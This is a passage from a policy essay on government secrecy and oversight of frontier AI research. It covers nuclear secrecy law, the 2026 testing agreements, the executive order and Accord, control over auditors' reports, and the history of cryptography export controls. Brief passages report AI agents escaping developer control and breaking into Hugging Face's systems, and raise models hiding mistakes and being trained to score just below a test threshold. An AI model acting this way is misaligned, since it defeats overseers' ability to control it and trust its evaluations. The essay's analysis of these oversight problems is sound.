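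They distinguish between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. Anyone can try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If users could retrieve a weapon design from the weights, the weights themselves might be born secret, from the moment training put the information there. The developer might not know this had happened, and could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

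The Act punishes communication that a person intends, or has reason to believe, will injure the United States. A developer could plead ignorance, but Zhang and Henderson think a prosecutor might cite its own warnings as evidence that it knew what its models might reveal. For example, Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This gives labs an unfortunate reason to publish fewer warnings, or to avoid looking for such risks.

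The argument is plausible for a model that discloses a weapon design, but it covers little of what frontier labs produce. A training algorithm contains no nuclear data, even if a model trained with it does. The Act does not cover skill at hacking or designing viruses. The main precedent is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts needn't follow. It is also unclear whether the 1998 regulation would require the secretary of energy to decide personally about each set of weights.

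If the weights were treated as Restricted Data, employees without clearances, including any foreign researchers the government declined to clear, might have to stop working with a model they had just trained. Officials would probably prefer to have the company remove the information or strengthen its filters. Zhang and Henderson recommend clear thresholds and a process for testing models before release. They also doubt that information controls are the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case, they suggest concentrating on the later steps that building a weapon requires, such as obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

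### A wider statute for AI research

Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of leading AI models to digital nuclear weapons. But the government used export law when it acted against Mythos and Fable in June 2026. A secrecy system for AI like the one for nuclear weapons would need a new statute, as would the national secrecy regime that some analysts have proposed.

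Mark and Scher, who work at two organisations concerned with dangerous AI, explain why a president probably couldn't create such a system alone. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to strike down a plan to push power plants towards cleaner energy. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly regard control of AI research as a major question.

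No existing statute is suited to keeping AI research from spreading. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets technical standards but has no power to enforce them. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to explicitly give a named agency authority over AI research.

The agency would also have to act quickly. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House may review a significant proposed rule for up to 90 days, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review may take another 90. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so by the time an agency redefined its secret categories this way, rivals would often already have the methods it was restricting. Congress could exempt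 the agency from these steps, and rules about military functions are already exempt from the public comment period.

The First Amendment would be harder to get around. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it is published, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think an AI secrecy law would lead to one. Classifying a paper doesn't physically prevent a journal from printing it, so officials would eventually have to ask a judge to forbid publication. They had to do so in 1971, when *The New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to block publication.

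The test Mark and Scher take from that case is whether publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. That wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence. The Court said only, in its own short opinion, that the government had not met its heavy burden. A future court might therefore word the standard differently, but it would be unlikely to make it easy for the government to meet.

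A foreign government that read a paper on how to train a model with half the computation would still have to obtain chips, train a model, find a harmful use for it and carry out an attack. The damage might be severe, but it would be neither direct nor immediate. Warren had a much simpler case in 1979, because the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known. Mark and Scher acknowledged in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and doubted that a court would restrain research because of speculative evidence, however large the risk. The dispute over Fable in June 2026 gave officials a more concrete danger to cite, but it concerned access to a finished model, not a research paper.

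They expect courts to be more tolerant of a law that requires companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Judges have accepted licensing systems that affect speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, courts can review refusals, and the government has to justify them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in subjects such as law, without proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. The government could use that reasoning to defend a law against releasing models that help people make biological weapons.

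All this assumes that somebody wants to publish. A lab that already keeps its training methods secret has little reason to object to a ban on publishing them, and might welcome a law that stopped departing employees from taking them to a competitor. It would object instead to having to get security clearance for every employee who handled a classified method, which would slow its work and exclude many foreign staff. The free speech challenge would more likely come from a university group or an open-weight developer that had found the same method independently.

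### Algorithms, weights and free speech

How hard a secrecy law would be to defend depends partly on what it restricts. Mark and Scher believe the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms as readable text and discuss them with each other, and graduate courses teach similar ones. Weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. The argument draws an analogy from *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s cryptography case that is weak precedent.

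The claim about algorithms is convincing for a paper or a lecture, but less so for the software a company runs to train its models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher also accept that commercial research may receive less protection than academic work. A lab might therefore have a strong right to describe its algorithm in an article and a weaker right to distribute a complete program that implements it.

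Their conclusion about weights is probably right in practice, but the reasons they emphasise are not the best ones. A digital photograph is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads one at a time, but it can be speech. They also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model. If so, banning the model would restrict a tool for producing protected speech, as a ban on printing presses would.

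The stronger argument is about function, since most people who download weights do so to run the model. Mark and Scher cite cases in which judges upheld restrictions on computer files for making guns, and allowed a prosecution for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, because the government had good reason to regulate what the software did. Some of those judges never decided whether the software was speech. If a court took the same view of weights, the government would have to show that its rule was substantially related to an important public interest. That standard is much easier to meet than proving immediate and irreparable damage, and the government could meet it even if the First Amendment covers weights. The Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software is speech when Mark and Scher wrote.

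On this view, the law would allow tighter control of weights than of algorithmic insights. A lab can also guard weights physically, because they are enormous files on its own servers, while a researcher can explain an algorithmic insight in conversation.

### Testing the Corson criteria

A secrecy law would also need a boundary that researchers could recognise in advance. The Corson panel proposed one in 1982 for the gray areas of university research, where it thought limited controls might be justified. Under its criteria, as the National Academies published them, there should be no restriction of any kind unless a technology meets all of these conditions:

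- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has a clear and direct military use, or it is dual-use and the research concerns how to make something.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or friendly nations that could also be the source have equally secure controls.

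The panel gave two examples of research that should stay free of restrictions. Work on monoclonal antibodies was advancing quickly but offered no significant military advantage. Aerodynamic design had obvious military value, but the field was mature and changed slowly.

The criteria were meant for government-supported university research, so applying them to a private lab can suggest where a sensible boundary might be but can't establish what the law allows. The table applies them to three things a lab might produce, replacing the Soviet Union with China.

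| Criterion | Training algorithm | Weights of a leading closed model | List of unpatched software vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development and application | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Military use or production technique | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Significant near-term advantage | Unclear | Pass while the model leads | Pass until developers fix the flaws |
| United States or secure allies the only source | Often fail, otherwise unclear | Pass while no rival has an equal model | Unclear |

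The algorithm that halves the cost of training easily meets the criterion on speed, because a lab can use it in its next training run. It has no direct military application, but it is a dual-use production technique, much like the "recipes" for making microchips that worried the panel. It is much harder to decide whether the algorithm gives China a near-term military advantage. A country short of advanced chips would benefit greatly from needing half as many, but its armed forces would benefit only through some later model and use. The panel didn't explain how to judge a technique that improves almost everything a little.

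The algorithm may well fail the condition about other sources. Chinese labs publish training methods, and several groups often work on the same problem. Even if nobody else has published the method, American officials can't tell whether a lab in Beijing has found it and kept it secret. Under the panel's rule, a technology must meet every condition before controls are justified, so such doubt should leave the algorithm unrestricted.

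The weights of a leading closed model have a stronger case for classification. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude in their own work, so the military application is direct. A foreign service that stole the weights could benefit from them almost at once. Whether the United States is the only source depends on whether the technology is the weights themselves or what the model can do. Only Anthropic has the weights of Mythos, but another developer may soon have a model with the same capabilities. The second reading is more sensible, since secrecy achieves little once an equivalent is free to download. On that reading, the weights qualify only while the model stays ahead, perhaps for a few months.

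The controls the panel had in mind would work badly for model weights. One was a 60-day period in which an agency could comment on a manuscript before publication but not block it. A closed lab submits no manuscript, and for an open-weight developer, 60 days could be half the time before a competitor catches up. The panel also recommended considering classification for government-supported research that would clearly lead to military products within a short time. Executive Order 13526 doesn't allow the government to classify weights that a company trained at its own expense.

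A list of software vulnerabilities found by a model is an unusual case because it is a set of facts rather than a technology. But attackers can use an unpatched flaw within days, its military use is obvious, and a flaw in a power grid's control software could give an adversary a serious advantage until somebody fixes it. Nobody can say whether the United States is the only source, because anyone with a copy of the software can look for the same flaw, and another country's intelligence service may already be exploiting it.

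The panel's criteria also leave out the benefit of disclosure. Keeping a software flaw secret leaves Americans' own computers exposed, whereas keeping a weapon design secret doesn't usually make them more vulnerable to that weapon. The program's maintainers have to learn about the flaw before they can repair it, and many of them are foreign nationals, whom the panel's other proposed control would have kept off the project.

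## The 2026 arrangement: early government access and confidential testing

Officials can't classify what a lab discovers with its own money, so they have mostly had to ask to see a model before its release. During 2026 they turned these requests into a regular arrangement. Labs let government testers use unreleased models, and the government promises to protect the labs' secrets while keeping its own tests secret. The terms come from a handful of agreements, an executive order and a one-page pledge, none of which legally obliges a lab to take part.

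### Agreements with five labs

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. On 5 May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Labs also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do when its filters don't interfere. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

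The announcement stayed online for less than a week and was gone by 11 May (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The department gave no explanation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times). CAISI kept testing models, so the deletion seems to have affected the publicity but not the agreements.

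The agreements give CAISI access but no authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the labs is legally required to act on its findings. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order took it offline, but its results apparently had little influence on that decision. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately.

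### The order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in May, but the White House postponed the ceremony after inviting AI executives to it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June he signed an almost identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

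The order required several agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

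The government's early access can last at most 30 days and ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a lab could give the government access for two days and still comply. It also doesn't set a length for the partners' stage.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not be covered, although CAISI's remit includes biological weapons. The order never mentions CAISI and gives the director of its parent institute only a consulting role. The Journal reported that some administration officials thought the order had directed a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

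The order also bars reading its framework as authorising mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required export licences for two of Anthropic's models. This doesn't formally conflict with the order, because the clause limits only the framework and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. But a lab deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows that officials have other ways to block the model. Anthropic has less choice than its competitors because, to get the June controls lifted, it promised to work with the government on future releases. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but stresses how much institutional machinery it creates.

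### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether they had taken part. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to release the details. It also cited a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the most advanced American products and exempt cheaper ones.

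The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

An example based on the order's text shows who learns what. Suppose a lab is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and asks the government to assess it. Officials run the classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides that the model is covered. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the lab may not learn how far the model exceeded the threshold. The lab then gives the agencies access on terms that protect its intellectual property and limit what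 officials may disclose. A bank and an electricity company might then use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems before the lab puts it on sale. Customers cannot tell whether the government tested the model, what the testers found or whether the lab changed anything as a result, unless the lab or the government tells them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". His statement confirms that a review took place, but not whether it found any serious problems.

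The government classifies its benchmark and withholds the framework, while the lab's research remains a trade secret that officials have agreed to protect. The preview reveals little of that research, because the order provides for access to a model, not for an account of how the lab trained it. Officials may therefore learn that a model can break into a power company's network but not learn about the algorithmic insight that made it so capable. If the lab uses the same insight in its next model, officials will have to wait for the lab to offer that model too.

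### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June, CAISI published assessments of what models could do and how they compared. Shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing them while agencies put the order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to weigh more heavily in evaluations. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers and published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources.

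The framework that was supposed to explain the halt was already complete in August, when members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. In November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It also had no permanent leader. The White House had removed one director in April, days after he started, and his replacement resigned within months. The centre had meanwhile become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and still received only $10 million a year.

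Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because a better-funded centre might test many more models without publishing any findings.

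Officials appear to have stopped the reports by instruction rather than by classifying them, which recalls the informal pressure of the early 1980s. This probably doesn't violate NSDD-189, which protects fundamental research. Routine product testing inside an agency may not qualify, and an agency can decide not to publish its own work. But the public lost a source of findings without anyone having to state that disclosure would damage national security.

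### The White House Accord

After AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control over the summer, Trump asked the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document contains four safety measures, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as layers of oversight that include internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards.

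The Accord's signatories differ from the labs that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft agreed to government testing but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among CAISI's five partners.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. The White House has considered giving it legal force, and has set deadlines in the meantime. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them after a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for making sure its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

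These dates make the Accord easier to check, for example by seeing whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. It is harder to establish whether the auditor does useful work. The Accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't set out how the reviews should work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can audit.

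Even a fully independent auditor would have trouble giving the public firm assurances. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Testing is harder when the model acts on its own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether the booking was correct and could miss a serious mistake along the way. An auditor needs the full record of what the agent did, and only the company can provide it.

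### Control over auditors' reports

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to be shifting, at least with some evaluators.

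The companies worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a lab, might take its secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second idea would protect secrets but also prevent an evaluator from comparing two labs directly.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but with new firms it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get used to working together. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

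Anthropic's reply therefore confirms that it wants a veto in some cases. Those cases could be common, because the Accord has six companies looking for auditors at once. OpenAI's position is more open, but how open depends on what counts as confidential. Suppose an evaluator finds that a particular training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes. Naming the method would reveal a trade secret, but omitting it would keep other labs from avoiding the same problem. A person with experience of such disputes told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Universities have long objected to prepublication review clauses in federal awards, and under this contract the reviewer is the company being evaluated.

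In July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from Redwood and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They spent six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

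METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had come out. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but acknowledged that a concern about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. An evaluator with the final say over every sentence can therefore still soften some of them, because the lab decides whether to invite anyone next time.

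In September evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. The last condition addresses the problem METR and Redwood described, but it may be the hardest to enforce, because a lab rarely has to explain why it didn't renew a contract.

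### The terms beside those of 1985

The table compares NSDD-189 with the two main parts of the new arrangement.

| Term | NSDD-189 | June order and testing framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal agencies that fund research | Agencies must run the process; labs may choose to join | Six companies, by a pledge no court can enforce |
| Default | Results stay unrestricted | Labs may release models freely; test results stay confidential | Research stays private; an auditor sees part of it |
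| Instrument of control | Classification | Classified benchmark and nondisclosure terms | Internal controls and contracts with auditors |
| Who decides | The funding agency, before the award | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the lab decides whether to submit them | The company, which also chooses its auditor |
| Is the rule public? | Yes | The order is; the benchmark and framework are not | Yes, but it doesn't explain how audits should work |
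| What the public receives | The research itself | Nothing, unless the lab or government chooses to disclose it | Whatever the auditor may publish under its contract |

The directive limited what the government could do to researchers. The June order contains one comparable limit, which is that it does not authorise licensing, but it mainly organises the government's access to models. A lab gives up little under the order and gains a relationship with officials who could make its next release difficult.

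Classification also serves a different purpose than it did in 1985, when it was the exception that allowed everything else to stay open. Under the June order, the government classifies its own test, which doesn't make any of the lab's work more open. A model below the threshold is not labeled a "covered frontier model", but its training method remains as secret as before.

The public has lost the most access. Under the Cold War bargain, it could read the research in journals. In 2026 it can read the June order, the list of the Accord's signatories, and whatever the labs decide to release.

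### Whether the secrecy is justified

The best argument for the preview is that it gives defenders a head start. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws, it matters whether hospitals and power companies get to use it before criminals do. The June order also creates a clearinghouse, run by agencies with voluntary help from industry, to check reported flaws and coordinate how patches are distributed. The benefit depends largely on how quickly people install the patches, and the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order is meant to help may need longer than a few weeks.

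There is also a good case for keeping the benchmark's contents secret. Realistic hacking tasks could teach attackers new techniques, and a lab that knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them or to score just below the threshold. Semafor's columnist adds that early knowledge of offensive capabilities is strategically valuable and that a government would want to keep it private anyway.

But these reasons apply only to the test questions and some of the results. They don't explain why the public can't know which companies took part, what kind of ability makes a model "covered", or how many models have crossed the threshold. The same columnist suggests that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, the framework may contain little, but that is a poor reason to withhold it.

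Critics often compare AI models with drugs and cars, whose makers don't face secret safety tests. The Associated Press notes that the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because crash data doesn't help anyone attack a car. It works better for criteria and procedures, which regulators can publish without revealing every test. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which asked the White House to release the framework, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Without the criteria, outsiders can't judge whether officials treated two companies alike. Unequal treatment is a reasonable worry, since the Pentagon tried to cut off one of the leading labs over a contract dispute the same year.

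Developers also lack a clear threshold because the criteria are unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the framework with the White House, so they presumably know roughly what it requires. A smaller developer may have to ask officials about each model, and they will base their answer on a benchmark the developer cannot see.

The order doesn't provide for an appeal from the NSA director's decision, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A lab that disagrees with the designation can argue with the same officials or decline to take part. A hospital or competitor that would object to the director letting a dangerous model through will probably never learn about the decision.

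## Cryptography: an earlier attempt with researchers outside government control

The US government has tried once before to restrain a technology that academics and companies were developing without its permission. In the mid-1970s, people outside the government began to invent strong methods of encryption. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had largely had the field to itself. Officials first asked researchers to show them papers before publication, and later relied on export law to limit what companies could sell. They have used similar methods with AI labs, but the encryption dispute ended after about 25 years, so its outcome is known.

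### The first warnings

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the most advanced techniques before the 1970s were classified and served mainly military, diplomatic and intelligence users. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, which is impractical for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The idea later made internet commerce possible. An internal NSA history declassified in 2009 records that the agency had regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to any secrets.

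In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might expose it and the authors to prosecution under arms export law. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson Report, the writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would give them legal backing, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own initiative.

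The government had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received an order not to disclose the principles of his encryption device to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reasons, end date or means of appeal. After public protests, the Patent Office rescinded it that June, and in October it lifted a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers had designed.

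The NSA also tried to use federal grants to influence research. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system. He warned that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men seek support from the NSA instead. The foundation funded them anyway, but Adleman's award required him to show the foundation any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a change, even though it already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA.

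### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The NSA had no such control over researchers who received no federal money. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 study for Congress, states that no statute let the agency require review of their papers before publication. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), Diffie and Landau write that the agency hoped the group would recommend legal restraints, and that the government wanted the kind of "born classified" control it claimed over nuclear information.

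The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In 1981 the group proposed one in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Authors and journals would remain free to ignore the result.

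Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, but this did not happen. The National Research Council found the voluntary procedure still in effect in 1996.

The agency seems to have objected rarely at first. By 1982 it had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors, according to Wallerstein. By 1984 it had received about 200 and challenged nine, the Office of Technology Assessment reported. Authors modified six of these and withdrew three. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93 percent, which implies somewhat more frequent objections, unless the agency was counting differently. The National Research Council saw no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

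These numbers cover only the papers that authors chose to submit. Some mathematicians refused to take part, and a student who avoided the subject for fear of trouble would not be counted. The figures also do not show that the review protected anything important. The NSA worried less about the average paper than about a single "blockbuster" that reported a radical breakthrough. It also disliked reviewing manuscripts that journal referees were already reading.

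Researchers tolerated the system because it did little to hinder publication. The NSA reviewed papers at the same time as the journals did, and authors who rejected the agency's advice could still publish. Some researchers also thought the security concerns were reasonable. The NSA accepted the arrangement because it had no legal means of getting more. The field was unusually easy to review. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewers worked for an agency that used cryptography every day. He cautioned that most other sciences lacked these conditions.

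The case closest to that of a frontier lab involved a company, Xerox. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist there, wrote a paper on fast, cheap encryption in software. Xerox showed it to officials while seeking an export licence for a program, said the NSA had asked it not to publish, and held the paper back. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that people close to Xerox said it feared for its business with the agency, whereas a Xerox vice president called the delay a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. But Merkle had already sent copies to colleagues, and one of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide.

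### Export licences for software

Although the government could not stop the research, it could restrict the products through export law, which classed encryption as a munition. A company needed individual approval that named the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that approval took weeks or months, and that companies selling through resellers often did not know who their final customers were. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

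These rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building a second, stronger version for domestic customers was expensive, so many Americans got the exportable version. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. The NSA disputed that the rules had this effect in written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). It said it knew of no company that export law had prevented from making or using encryption at home, and that it approved over 90 percent of the licence applications referred to it. But the approval rate would not account for any companies that weakened their products before applying because they expected a refusal.

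Arguments over how much to weaken a product centred on the length of the key. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer of the time could search them in about a month. The federal government's own published standard used 56-bit keys, which have 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as many possible values, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to search them.

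In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that used 80-bit keys but gave federal agencies copies of them. Almost every written comment on the proposed standard opposed it. The government adopted the standard in 1994, but the chip had few buyers.

Meanwhile the software was spreading without licences. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in the field, had written Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the publication.

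### *Bernstein v. Department of State*

In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued the State Department over whether the government could require a licence for publishing such code. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, and he argued that the export rules stopped him from teaching his algorithm, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online.

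Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code, the text programmers write, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. When the Commerce Department took over most encryption exports, she struck down its rules as well. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision two to one. *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page by EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein, describes this as a ruling that the First Amendment protects source code.

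The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit issued a short order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrawing the earlier opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its regulations in January 2000 and the case went back to Patel. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that in 2003 she dismissed the claim against the Commerce Department because Bernstein had not shown that it would use the new rules against him. She dismissed the rest of the case that October, after the government said it would not enforce parts of the regulations.

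Bernstein therefore won four decisions without establishing a precedent that binds other courts. A withdrawn opinion has no legal force, a trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges, and the dismissals left the constitutional question open. Mark and Scher also think the reasoning would apply narrowly, to software used directly in academic research. A company's unpublished training code is very different from such software. *Junger v. Daley*, the similar case that a different appeals court decided in 2000, is stronger authority because the court never withdrew its opinion.

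### Why the export rules gave way

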